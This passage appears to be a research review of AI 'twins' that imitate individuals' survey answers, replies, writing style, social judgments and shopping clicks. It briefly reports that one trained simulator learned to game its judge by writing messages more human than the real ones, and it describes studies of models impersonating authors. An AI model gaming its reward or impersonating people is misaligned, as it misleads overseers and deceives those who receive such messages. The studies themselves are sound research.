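The interview study's 85% is the better result, though lower, because the interview twins beat a simple baseline and the Twin-2K-500 twins did not. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored about 75% on the interview study's questions, so the interview twins evidently did contain information about individuals' opinions. The comparison between the two studies is rough, because one counted exact matches and the other gave credit for near misses.

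The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining difference. The General Social Survey asks about topics such as religion and politics, and someone who talks about his life for two hours is likely to mention both. Peng and colleagues object that, without the transcripts, nobody outside the team can check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test. In economic games, which are further from what people usually say about themselves, the interview twins' correlations across people were only 0.02 to 0.11, no better than the survey twins' on new questions. Both kinds of twin seem to do best on questions close to what their interview or survey already covers.

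Studies of fine-tuning have also reached different conclusions, partly because of their training data. Joon Sung Park and Michael Bernstein, two members of the interview team, worked with Akaash Kolluri to create Socrates by fine-tuning the model Qwen2.5 on people's responses in 170 social science experiments. Wang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that fine-tuning can improve prediction in studies outside the training data. However, the Socrates study mainly compared distributions of answers, which a model can match without predicting each person's answer correctly.

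Ahn and colleagues scored Socrates on individuals instead. One version explained 7.6% of the variation in deviations in the experiments it was trained on, but only 0.7% in 40 others. A second version, trained to prefer people's actual responses over alternatives, explained 3.7% and 1.8%, respectively. GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't fine-tuned on any of the experiments, explained 1.5% and 1.8%. Socrates was built from a different model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it gives little reason to think the gains carried over to new experiments.

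The other fine-tuned models were trained on Twin-2K-500 itself. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' answers to the original survey, then tested it on the mega-study, whose questions were not in the training data. Fine-tuning made the model's answers more varied but no closer to those of the individuals it was imitating. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 points to 1.7, and the gap between its average answers and people's grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers noticed that the fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, which may be one cause.

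Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 participants' records with their answers attached, and recovery fell from 5.7 points to 0.5. They didn't report which participants they used or exactly what the training rewarded, so it is hard to say what went wrong.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Another way to improve a twin is to correct its answers with human data, without changing the model. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that no human has answered yet. The method assumes that twins capture how answers to different questions are related, even if they are wrong about individuals.

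Suppose that a film is so new that no one has rated it. The researchers ask the twins of several hundred people to rate it along with many older films. They then find weights $\beta_j$ that predict the twins' ratings of the new film from their ratings of the older ones:

$$\text{twin's rating of the new film} \approx \sum_j \beta_j \times \text{twin's rating of older film } j$$

Finally, they apply the same weights to each person's real ratings of the older films. If the twins' ratings of the new film rise and fall with their ratings of two older heist films, the method predicts that people who liked those two will like the new one. The method first puts all the ratings of a film on a common scale, so it could still predict who likes the new film more even if every twin overrated heist films by a full star.

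In a test with real film ratings, the researchers chose 500 users and 500 films. They built each twin from the user's ratings of 250 films and tested it on the other 250, treating each in turn as the new film. The twins' own predictions had an average correlation of 0.349 with people's ratings. When the researchers added the user's ratings of the other test films to the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.406. When they used those ratings to correct the predictions instead, it reached 0.516. All ten versions of the correction did better than the twins' own predictions, with or without the added ratings. The language model evidently made poor use of the ratings in its prompt, just as the survey twins failed to use some of the information in their records.

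Fan and colleagues also applied the method to thirteen versions of the Twin-2K-500 twins. Across all their tests, the best correction improved the correlation by between 11% and 417%. A large percentage improvement can still leave a poor likeness if the original correlation was very low. For example, a rise from 0.05 to 0.26 would be an improvement of about 420%.

Their mathematical analysis shows when the correction should work. The patterns that link questions among the twins must also hold among people, and the prediction must use many older questions, because each person's answer to any one of them is noisy. Film ratings suit these conditions well, but a user's first decision about whether to lend money to her brother probably doesn't, because there may be no relevant earlier answers. The method also needs twins of many people to learn the patterns, though a company with millions of users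 could supply those.

### Replacing some of the people asked

Wang and colleagues ask whether twins can at least reduce the number of people whom researchers need to survey. Their approach builds on prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a smaller sample of human answers to correct a larger set of predictions. For an average, one version is

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar{t}_{\text{all}} - \bar{t}_{\text{sample}})$$

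where $\bar{y}$ is the average human answer, $\bar{t}$ is the average twin answer, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the twins receive. If the twins of the people in the sample answer higher than twins in general, the sample probably contains too many people who answer high, and the formula lowers the estimate. A bias shared by all the twins cancels out in the subtraction.

How much this reduces the number of people needed depends on the correlation $r$ between people's answers and those of their own twins, so likeness to individuals matters even to a researcher who only wants an average. With the best $\lambda$ and a very large supply of twins, $n$ human answers become as informative as $n/(1 - r^2)$ without twins. At the mega-study's average correlation of about 0.20, 1,000 human answers would be as informative as about 1,042. Halving the number of people would require a correlation of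 about 0.71.

Ahn and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.028 between agents' and people's answers across 12 behavioural studies that Wang and colleagues reconstructed from Twin-2K-500. At that level, adding the agents' answers would make 1,000 human answers as precise as 1,001. Researchers must also estimate the best $\lambda$, the weight given to the agents' answers, from the human sample, and when that sample was small, the gains in precision were often unstable.

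The low correlations might have arisen because the tasks had little to do with the records, so the team added a study of what Democrats and Republicans believe the other party thinks of them, where a person's own party should matter a great deal. They also tried several models and different descriptions of each person. Newer models and fuller descriptions improved some scores but didn't reliably reduce the number of people who had to be asked. The participants in Twin-2K-500 had never answered the questions in the added study, so the researchers had to take their correction from a different group of people. They therefore treat those results as a check on agreement with the earlier study, not as proof that the twins were accurate for the people they represented.

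## Agents built from chat logs and writing samples

A survey twin chooses between options that somebody else has written, but an agent that answers messages in its user's name has to write the answer itself. Its reply can differ from the user's in content or in style. Suppose a friend asks Omar to help him move house on Saturday, and Omar would reply "cant sorry, back's gone again". If the agent accepts in Omar's clipped style, it sounds like him but leaves the friend expecting help that won't come. If it declines in three gracious sentences, it doesn't sound like Omar, but the friend still learns that he can't help.

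### Recognising a reply and writing one

The test most like a survey question asks a model to pick which of several replies a person sent. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TwinVoice*, built such a test from the messages of 2,500 Telegram users and the posts of 2,000 people on Chinese microblogs. They gave each model some of the person's earlier messages (about 30 for Telegram, 15 for the microblogs), then something new to respond to and four possible replies. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing the real reply 84.4% of the time on Telegram and 53.9% on the microblogs. Guessing would score 25% on either.

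The models then had to write the reply themselves. GPT-5 compared each attempt with the real reply and scored it from 1 to 5 for opinion, logic and style. Claude Sonnet 4 again scored highest on Telegram, but with only 1.67. Its replies barely resembled the real ones, although it had picked out the real message more than four times in five.

The wrong options may explain part of the high score for picking. The paper describes the Telegram ones in one place as real replies from similar conversations and in another as written by GPT-5. If GPT-5 wrote them, a model could often find the user's message just by looking for the one a human wrote. The researchers also cut the messages from 438,975 to 6,150, dropping very short ones and near-duplicates and keeping only the tenth with the most distinctive wording. The test therefore contains few routine messages like "ok, see you at 6", which make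 up much of what an agent would send for its user.

People also found the task hard. Three annotators answered 50 of the microblog questions and averaged 64%, while GPT-5 scored 60%. This two-question difference is far too small to show who is better. The annotators had never met the users, so their score doesn't show how well a friend would do.

Across all the tests, including some with characters from novels, the models did best on vocabulary and opinions and worst on tone and remembering facts about the person. In an agent, poor memory is probably the worse fault, because a friend may overlook an odd tone but will notice if the agent asks how a dog that died last year is doing.

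### Copying the tone and losing the opinion

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that an obvious remedy, fine-tuning the model on what people have written, can make things worse. The researchers collected 216,000 replies by 26,000 people, including comments on news videos, book reviews, advice on Reddit, conversations with AI assistants, and emails by 399 people from the archive of the energy company Enron. A language model summarised up to 20 of each person's earliest replies as a profile, except for the AI assistants' users, whom the researchers couldn't reliably identify. The researchers then tested whether their models could write each person's later replies.

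A second language model compared the content of each generated reply with that of the real one and lowered the score for anything missing or added. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion weights, averaged 9.5% without further training. Its average fell to 6.5% after fine-tuning on people's real replies. The fine-tuned model matched people's tone well, but its replies were too long and often took the opposite side from the person.

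Most of the words that fine-tuning makes more probable carry little of the user's opinion. For example, "Honestly this is a great idea lol" and "honestly this is a terrible idea lol" differ by one word in seven. A model can therefore learn most of what fine-tuning trains it to predict without learning which of the two the user would write.

HumanLM, the researchers' own version, learns from the opinion more directly. During training, the model states what the person believes, wants, values or feels, what position they take, and how they would communicate it (bluntly or with evidence, for example). The judge compares these statements with the real reply, and training makes the accurate ones more likely. The model also learns to write replies that follow from the statements. HumanLM averaged 13.2%, the best result of any method tested. It scored 25.6% on Reddit advice but only 6.7% on email.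 Email may be harder because a reply often depends on something that isn't in any profile, such as what two colleagues agreed in person.

People judged HumanLM more favorably. The researchers asked 111 people about their values and ways of communicating, had each of them reply to a Reddit post, and then showed them three simulated versions of their reply. HumanLM's version averaged 6.5 out of 10 for similarity and was the closest of the three for 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for the same model without HumanLM's training. But the posts were about things like family quarrels, where many people give similar advice, so a reply could seem close to someone's own without reflecting much about them.

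### Training a model to pass as its user

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Turing-RL, a method that trains a model to write replies a judge can't tell from the user's own. The model isn't trained to match the user's actual reply, because a person could answer the same message in many ways. The name refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if an examiner can't distinguish its answers from a person's.

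The researchers used two datasets. PRISM contains conversations between AI assistants and 1,500 people from 75 countries, 1,288 of whom had enough conversations to be useful. The other dataset came from 1,282 people in 14 Reddit forums. For each person, the researchers set aside a few past conversations or threads as a record. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, condensed this record into short notes on the person's preferences, verbal quirks, style, usual message length and background. The model being trained, again Qwen3-8B, received both the record and the notes.

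Training began with ordinary fine-tuning on real replies, each accompanied by a machine-written explanation of why the person might have sent it. The main stage then worked as follows. The model read a conversation up to the point where the user was about to speak, and drafted four versions of the next message. A much larger model, the judge, saw each draft beside the real message, in random order, together with the user's record. It considered what each message responded to, what the writer was trying to achieve and how it was worded, and gave a score $s$ from 1 (the real message is certainly the user's) to 7 (the draft is). The draft's reward was

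$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

Suppose the four drafts score 2, 3, 5 and 6. Their rewards are 0.17, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67, which average 0.46. Training raises the probability of the two drafts above the average and lowers that of the other two. A 6 gets the same reward as a 5 because, in early trials, the model had learned to get high scores from the judge by writing messages that seemed more human than the real ones. The researchers also penalised drafts that were much longer or shorter than the real message.

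In one example from the training data, a user who typed in lowercase and often left out question marks asked where rain comes from. The assistant explained and offered to say more about the water cycle. The user's next message was "is it safe to drink the rain", and the model's draft of that message was "What is the water cycle?" The draft follows more naturally from the offer, but the judge gave it only a 3, mainly because of the capital letter and the question mark.

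The researchers tested the finished model on 128 people from PRISM and 102 from Reddit whose messages were not in its training data. All its information about them came from the record in the prompt, and training had only taught it how to use such records.

In the human test, 360 participants each read the histories of ten users and chose which of two replies each user had written. The test covered 100 users from each source, and six participants judged each pair of replies. Participants picked the Turing-RL model's reply over the user's own 57% of the time on chat and 50% on Reddit, each with a margin of error of about five points. They picked the reply of a model trained to match the content of the real reply 50% of the time on chat and 52% on Reddit. For a model with only the initial fine-tuning, the rates were 49% and 41%.

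A perfect copy would score 50%, because participants could only guess. A score of 57% means that they picked the model's reply as the user's more often than the real one. The model's replies were probably more typical of the user than what the user actually said next. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored replies on how well they fitted the conversation and the user's past behaviour, also rated the model's chat messages above the real ones.

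The test was fairly lenient, though. The participants knew each user only from about 1,100 to 1,300 words of history, and half of them judged a pair of chat messages in under 40 seconds. The user's friends or colleagues might be much harder to convince.

### Passing as a person without matching them

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the real message's content the model reproduced, using a stricter version of Wu and colleagues' judge. The judge lists up to three key points in the real message and scores the generated message from 0 to 1 on each. The average is the coverage $C$. The judge then sets a penalty $P$ for anything unsupported or irrelevant, and the final score is $C - P$, or zero if that is negative. For example, a reply that makes one of two key points perfectly, misses the other and adds a doubtful claim might get a coverage of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.3, for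 a score of 20%.

On this measure, the Turing-RL model scored around 5% on chat and 3% on Reddit. A reply can lose all its marks for adding something wrong, so these scores aren't the percentage of replies that were right. They are still very low for a model whose replies strangers accepted as the user's at least half the time.

One of the published examples shows how both results can be true. A user complained that people no longer know how to talk to each other, and asked the assistant whether the cause was technology or just life. The assistant said that it comes down to priorities and values. The user actually replied in agreement, but thought the tech companies could be to blame. The model's reply was that we have the technology to connect more than ever, and it ended "why dont we try harder". It is just as casual as the real reply, and even has the missing apostrophe, but it puts the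 blame on everyone instead of the tech companies.

Replies that sound human but don't match what a particular user would say hardly matter when the purpose is to train a chatbot on realistic users, because somebody might well have said them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues intend their simulators for studying people in aggregate, not for reproducing identifiable individuals, and they warn that the same ability could be used for impersonation. In an agent that speaks for its user, such replies are the worst kind of error, because a reply that sounded wrong would at least prompt the reader to ask whether the user had really written it.

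A little information about a user's manner seems to be enough for the model to pass as that user. When the researchers gave the model only the short notes on each user, without the past conversations, its replies were about as hard to tell from the user's as before, but they matched the content of the real replies less closely.

The 5% score is hard to interpret because people vary too. Nobody asked the PRISM participants to write the same message twice, so there is no retest consistency to compare it with. If a user's own second attempt would score only 15%, then 5% isn't so bad. The room for variation also depends on the task. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried the chat-trained model on dialogues in which users were getting something done, such as booking a ride, the content score rose to 32%. The model still made consequential mistakes. In one dialogue, after the assistant had found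 a car, the real user asked when it would arrive, whereas the model asked for the pickup address.

### Why large models sound like assistants

The larger models GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B were only slightly better at passing as the user than Qwen3-8B was before its training, though Qwen3.5-397B has about fifty times as many weights. Their replies were long, polished and full of qualifications. Writing as the user in the conversation about technology, GPT-5 told the assistant that it had given a non-answer and demanded "two concrete fixes, not platitudes".

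Training to please people who rate answers explains some of this. In chat, another cause is that developers usually train an assistant on its own side of the conversation, so it reads users' messages but gets little or no practice writing them. Users do things that would count as faults in an assistant, such as changing the subject, leaving a question half-formed or ignoring most of a long answer. A more capable assistant has generally had more training away from these habits, so it may not be any better at imitating users. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite research by Tarek Naous and others which found that assistant training leaves models poorly suited to the user's role.

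However, training a model to write like users in general doesn't teach it to imitate a particular user. Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's side of conversations. When Wu and colleagues tested it on chats, it scored 2.5% for matching what the user said next, while HumanLM scored 6.1%.

Sounding like an assistant can even improve the content score. On Reddit, GPT-5 matched the content of the real comments unusually well, probably because its long replies made so many points that some were bound to be the user's. An agent that replied this way would also commit its user to points she didn't intend to make.

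### How an authorship measure works

The studies so far rely on human or AI judges to decide whether a reply sounds like a particular person. Forensic linguists have more developed methods for this, because courts sometimes need to know who wrote a message. Their methods depend on habits that writers seldom notice, such as how often they use "although", where they put commas and which phrases they repeat.

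An impersonator can copy how often someone uses a punctuation mark without copying how they use it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she used semicolons a lot and did the same. Linguists could still tell his emails from hers because she used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

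Some methods count such features directly. They may first replace the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their part of speech, so that two texts don't look alike merely because both are about football. Other methods turn each text into an embedding, here a list of numbers that should be similar for texts by the same person. The distance between two texts with lists $u$ and $v$ is usually

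$$d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

The distance between two texts is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart a person's own texts usually are. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, compared two Amazon reviews by each of 2,144 reviewers, then the same number of pairs by different reviewers. Reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and reviews by different people 0.371. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265. A random same-author pair was closer than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time. The groups overlap, so some people's reviews look as though two people wrote them.

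An imitation passes if it is classified as the same author's writing. This test doesn't measure whether the supposed author would agree with what the imitation says.

### Six models and a hundred reviewers

In December 2025 and January 2026, Gupta and Ishihara then asked six models to imitate 100 of the reviewers. Each prompt contained three reviews by one reviewer, totaling about 2,100 words, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. A simple prompt asked for the same style, while a more detailed one listed features to imitate and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

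| Model | Passed as the reviewer's | Exact sentence matches, simple prompt | Exact sentence matches, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |

On average, Claude's reviews differed in style from the reviewer's own about as much as another person's would. Reviews from the four models ranked below it differed even more.

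Gemini's lead came largely from copying. When the researchers compared each person's reviews with one another, they found 58 exact sentence matches across all 100 people. Gemini's reviews had more than ten times as many matches with the samples in the prompt, and the instruction not to copy made little difference. Sometimes Gemini changed a sentence just enough to fit the new product. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced the company's name with "the developers". The result sounds like the reviewer because most of the words are hers, but she wrote them about something else. An agent that recycles its user's old messages in this way may repeat a complaint or a promise in a situation where the user never made it.

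Even the imitations that passed may not have been very close. The researchers had chosen the 100 people whose style varied least, and the reviews they used from each person were only 0.131 apart on average. An imitation that barely passed would be twice as far from those reviews as they were from each other. Choosing these people probably also made the task easier, since the models did better when a person's samples were more consistent. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Someone with a plain but consistent style may therefore be easier to imitate than someone whose style changes with the reader.

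### Where imitation does better

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could imitate the writing of 400 people across four genres. They summarised something each person had written, gave a model the summary and five other samples of that person's writing, and asked it to write the text in the same style. They then used a neural network to predict whether the result and the original had the same author. As a baseline, they gave four of the models only the summary.

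| Genre | Passed with five samples | Passed with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Enron emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Imitation scores are nearly perfect for news and email, but they can't be measuring much of a journalist's style, because a model that had never seen a journalist's writing passed as that journalist more than nine times in ten (last column). The scores are probably high because the generated text had the same content as the original, and because news and business email follow conventions that leave less room for individual habits. Blogs leave far more room, and the models mostly failed to imitate bloggers. Raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference in any genre.

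Text that passed as a particular person's could still be identified as machine-written. GPTZero, a program that detects machine-written text, classified almost none of GPT-4o's news articles as human-written, although 95% of them had passed as the journalist's. Its results varied greatly between models, and Wang, Tripto and colleagues suspect that it recognises text from OpenAI's models better than text from others.

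Zeng and Nini reached a less favourable result for email. They gave GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and had it rewrite a text by somebody else in that person's style, using emails from Enron, text messages and tweets. Six established verification methods then scored the results as a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LLR} = \log \frac{p(\text{evidence} \mid \text{same author})}{p(\text{evidence} \mid \text{different authors})}$$

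A positive score is evidence that the author is the same, a negative score is evidence that the authors are different, and a score near zero favours neither. The scores were mostly negative in all three genres, so the imitations generally failed. Scores were closest to zero for email and most negative for tweets, so formal writing was again the easiest to imitate. Prompts that had the model plan, draft several versions and vote on them worked no better overall than a one-sentence request.

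Differences in content probably explain most of the gap between the two email results. Wang, Tripto and colleagues compared each imitation with an original on the same subject, while Zeng and Nini started from another person's text and, for three of their methods, hid the words that reveal the subject. Zeng and Nini also point out that Wang, Tripto and colleagues trained their own verifier instead of using an established one. Zeng and Nini's test is more relevant to an agent that answers new messages, because the user hasn't already written the reply for the agent to work from.

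All three style studies only put writing samples in the prompt, and newer models or fine-tuning on the person's own writing might do better. But Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o used a wider range of words than the people it imitated and repeated itself less, which more samples alone may not fix. Gupta and Ishihara found that most of their models also reused the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did. People tend to say the same thing the same way. If someone has signed off with "right, must dash" for twenty years, her agent would write a different farewell each time.

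## Agents tested on meeting strangers and shopping

An agent that meets people or shops for its user has to judge something new, such as a stranger or a pair of shoes. Researchers have compared twins with real people on both tasks, looking at how much strangers liked each other after a call and what shoppers clicked next.

### A first meeting between twins

Some matching platforms let their users' AI twins talk to each other to estimate whether the users would get on. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen et al., 2026) tests whether such conversations predict how well people get on. The researchers used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. Many people had taken part in several calls, so the researchers held back 355 calls between 710 different people and built each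 person's twin from their other calls.

Each twin was Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. Its persona contained the person's age, sex, education and personality ratings, plus three excerpts of about 400 words from their other calls. The two twins in a pair talked, each given only its own persona, and then answered the same question about liking that the people had answered. The researchers tried four versions of the twins and ran four conversations per pair with each version, 5,680 in total. They averaged the ratings for each pair and measured how well the twins' ranking of the pairs matched the people's ranking.

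| What the prediction used | Correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
| Personas only, no conversation | 0.218 |
| Questionnaires | 0.242 |
| Simulated conversation | 0.277 |
| Text of the real conversation, rated by the same model | 0.321 |
| Questionnaires and rating history | 0.330 |

The two questionnaire rows come from ridge regressions fitted on other calls. The rating history covers the ratings each person gave and received in their other calls, which the twins never saw.

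A correlation of 0.277 is weak. A matching service that used predictions with this correlation to choose between two pairs would pick the pair who liked each other more about 59% of the time, assuming that both sets of ratings roughly follow a bell curve. With the regression that uses rating history, it would be right about 61% of the time without any simulation. The 0.277 comes from a second, exploratory round with longer conversations. In the first round, which the researchers had planned in advance, the correlation was 0.231.

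The twins' conversations contained some information that the regression lacked. After the researchers removed everything that questionnaires and rating history could predict, a correlation of 0.156 remained (95% interval 0.047 to 0.262). But adding the twins' ratings to the regression improved its predictions by only 0.026, which could easily be due to chance.

### Where the prediction comes from

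Ye and colleagues swapped conversations and personas to test whether a twin's rating depended on the conversation or only on the persona in its prompt. When the model rated a simulated conversation between two other people's twins, the correlation fell to −0.038. When it rated the right conversation with somebody else's persona, or with none, most of the correlation remained. The persona alone predicted almost nothing beyond what the regression already did.

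The researchers conclude that the simulated conversation carries the signal that predicts liking. When they gave the model both personas and asked it to predict liking directly, the correlation was only 0.181. A conversation can show how two personas fit together, although it can't contain facts about the two people that were missing from their personas. For example, if Lena's excerpts show her asking a lot of questions and Omar's show him answering in one word, their twins' conversation may turn into an interrogation. A model that only read about them could miss this.

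Twins' small talk preserved most of what the model could learn from real small talk, but their negotiations preserved much less. In a pilot study, Ye and colleagues used 1,030 pairs of people who had negotiated over camping supplies and then rated how much they liked each other. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.523 with people's own when based on the real negotiations, and 0.159 when based on negotiations between their twins. A regression that used only what the researchers knew beforehand did better than the twins, at 0.227.

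### Making the twins sound like their humans

The other three versions of the twins tested whether making a twin talk more like the person helps. One had an adapter trained on all participants' speech, one had a steering vector for each person, and one had both. The twins with both scored 0.077 lower than the basic twins in the planned first round, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.183 lower in the exploratory second round, with an interval from 0.066 to 0.294.

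Transcripts from the second round suggest that the adapter and the steering vector made the predictions worse by damaging the conversations they depended on. Twins with the adapter repeated a whole sentence of four or more words in about 70% of their conversations, compared with 6% for the basic twins and none of the real calls. Twins with only the steering vector repeated themselves in 38% of their conversations and spoke in turns of 18 words, while real people typically used four.

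This is evidence against these two techniques, but not against giving a twin a convincing voice, because the steered twins may never have sounded much like their humans. Even after the researchers retrained the steering vectors, using a person's own vector did not improve predictions of how that person spoke in text held back from training.

### Holding a conversation and judging it

An agent that represents one person needs to know whether she liked the stranger, not just whether the two got on. In 223 of the pairs, one person liked the other more than they were liked back. The twins identified which person in only 53–54% of these pairs, not reliably better than guessing. A twin could therefore hold a pleasant conversation and then ask for a second meeting that its user would have declined.

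The twins also rated strangers lower than people did, averaging 4.3 to 4.5 compared with 6.0. Telling each twin, in one sentence, its human's average rating of strangers raised the twins' mean to 5.7 and nearly halved their error, but the twins then mostly repeated the average they were given.

Suppose that Ruth usually gives strangers a 6 and Omar usually gives them a 5, but Ruth finds their call dull and Omar enjoys it. A twin that weighed the history would start from the usual rating and adjust it for the call, but one that echoes the history answers about 6 for Ruth and 5 for Omar, wrongly predicting that Ruth liked Omar more than he liked her. When Ye and colleagues gave twins another person's history, the correlation between the twins' ratings and those of their own humans fell from 0.284 to 0.005. With the right history, twins correctly identified who liked the other more in 57.8%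 of pairs, compared with 56.1% for predictions from the history alone.

The researchers then trained a separate component, a ridge regression, to do the weighing. After each call, they asked the twin seven questions, such as whether it felt liked and would talk to the other caller again. The regression, fitted on 574 other real calls, combined these answers with the person's questionnaire and rating history. Including the twins' answers raised the correlation between its predictions and individuals' own ratings from 0.204 to 0.260. The 95% interval for this gain of 0.056 just includes zero, running from −0.001 to 0.111.

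On simulated conversations, the component predicted how well pairs got on more accurately than the earlier regression, by 0.059 (interval 0.001 to 0.115). A version without the twins' answers gained 0.022, so part of the improvement came from using the history better. The component correctly identified who liked the other more about 61% of the time, with or without the twins' answers. Each person had only one to three past ratings, which may show that she rates generously but can't show much about whom she likes. Ye and colleagues recommend treating a twin's verdict as a hint for people to confirm by meeting.

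### Predicting a shopper's next click

A shopping session gives researchers a series of decisions to log, rather than the single rating per person that a call produces. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to record 51 people shopping on Amazon over four weeks. Participants also completed a survey about their personality and shopping habits, and could give a short interview. In the test, a model receives this information as a persona, along with the text of the web page and everything the person has done so far in the session. It must then predict the person's next action exactly, by naming the right button, typing the same search or leaving the site when the person does.

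GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 21.5% of 902 actions with the persona and 22.1% without it. As with the survey twins, more information about a person didn't necessarily make the imitation more accurate. Three other models scored between 8% and 16%.

Training on real sessions helped much more. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *OPeRA* by the same lead researchers, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on the remaining sessions. It fine-tuned the model to reproduce people's actions, then used reinforcement learning to reward exact matches. *Shop-R1* (2025) had already reported the same pattern, with poor results from prompting, better ones from fine-tuning and the best from adding reinforcement learning.

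The highest score on OPeRA so far comes from *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The system keeps a written record of what the shopper believes, intends and is unsure about. It proposes four possible actions and simulates two steps ahead for each. One model then scores how well each action fits the user, and another, trained on real sessions, scores how plausible that action is for shoppers in general.

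| System, given the person's persona | Next actions predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 7.3% |
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning only | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning only | 35.1% |
| Customer-R1, both kinds of training | 39.6% |
| ShopMind | 41.2% |

The model trained only with reinforcement learning, a useful baseline, favoured common clicks, such as those on search, review and purchase buttons. It scored higher than GPT-4.1 even though it almost never predicted typing and never predicted that anyone would leave. The difference between the top two systems is small enough to be chance. Hou and colleagues got only 27.8% when they reran Customer-R1, so scores from different teams are hard to compare.

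A simple rule does surprisingly well on a larger dataset too. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, tested models on Amazon sessions from 3,526 people. The best model without extra training correctly predicted 11.9% of actions, and the best fine-tuned model 17.3%. In the full dataset, 27,433 of the 31,865 sessions ended with the shopper leaving without buying. Because leaving is only the last action in a session, a rule that always predicted it would be right for about 14% of actions.

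### How much depends on the individual shopper

A model can predict many clicks from how people generally use a shopping site. When Wang and colleagues removed the persona from Customer-R1, its accuracy at predicting the next action fell only from 39.6% to 37.8%. When they gave it another person's persona, accuracy fell to 28.9%. The larger drop overstates how much the right persona helps, because a wrong one can mislead the model.

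The persona mattered more for predicting whether the shopper bought something or left. Without it, Customer-R1's score on this question, which penalises both missed and false predictions, fell from 79 to 60 out of 100. But the 90 test sessions came from 15 people, and the training data probably included other sessions by the same people. The persona may have helped partly by identifying each person, so the model could recall what they usually did. An agent with its user's order history would have the same advantage, but the result doesn't show that a survey and an interview are enough to predict a user's purchases.

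In tests on sessions from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, Hou and colleagues found that ShopMind correctly predicted 53.6% of actions. This fell to 51.0% without the component that scores how well an action fits the user, and to 44.7% without the component trained on shoppers in general. They also shuffled the user profiles for several systems. ShopMind's mix of actions then became less like the real person's, as it should if the system uses the profile, but the mixes from Customer-R1, Shop-R1 and the fine-tuned models became slightly more like the real person's.

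Past behaviour may be a better source for a persona than a survey. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 identify what else each person in OPeRA's logs could have chosen on a page and infer what preference would explain the choice. The model then condensed these inferences into a persona. With this persona, Opus correctly predicted 25.7% of next actions, compared with 17.1% using the survey and interview and 19.1% using no persona.

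The researchers caution that their persona describes specific shopping decisions, so its format may suit the test better. They may also have used the sessions being predicted to build the persona, since they describe holding sessions back only for a separate test. In that test, the model predicted which product categories 27 people would shop for in later sessions. It scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for repeating each person's past categories.

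*Large Behavior Model* (Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026), a company paper, reports a more favourable result from supermarket-style purchase records. It trained a model on the purchases of 1,500 retail customers and tested whether the model could tell what they had bought from similar products they hadn't. The model was right 95.9% of the time when the prompt stated how similar the product was to the customer's past purchases. Without any such evidence, its accuracy was close to chance. The high accuracy therefore depended mostly on the similarity calculation, which the model didn't do.

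### What clicks and survey answers measure

Modecrua and colleagues point out that what people say about themselves in surveys often differs from what logs show they do. A man may report that he always compares prices and then buy the first batteries he sees. A twin built from his survey would compare prices, unlike one built from his log. The log is the better guide for an agent meant to imitate him, but the survey may be better for an agent that acts on his behalf, because it describes how he would like to shop.

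Chen and colleagues also predicted OPeRA participants' answers to 12 questions about shopping attitudes, with an accuracy of 76.6%. This score can't be compared directly with the 25.7% of clicks predicted correctly, because the survey measure gives partial credit for near misses on a five-point scale. Always choosing the midpoint would score 70% if people's answers were evenly spread over the five points. A web page may offer dozens of links, and predicting the wrong one earns no credit.

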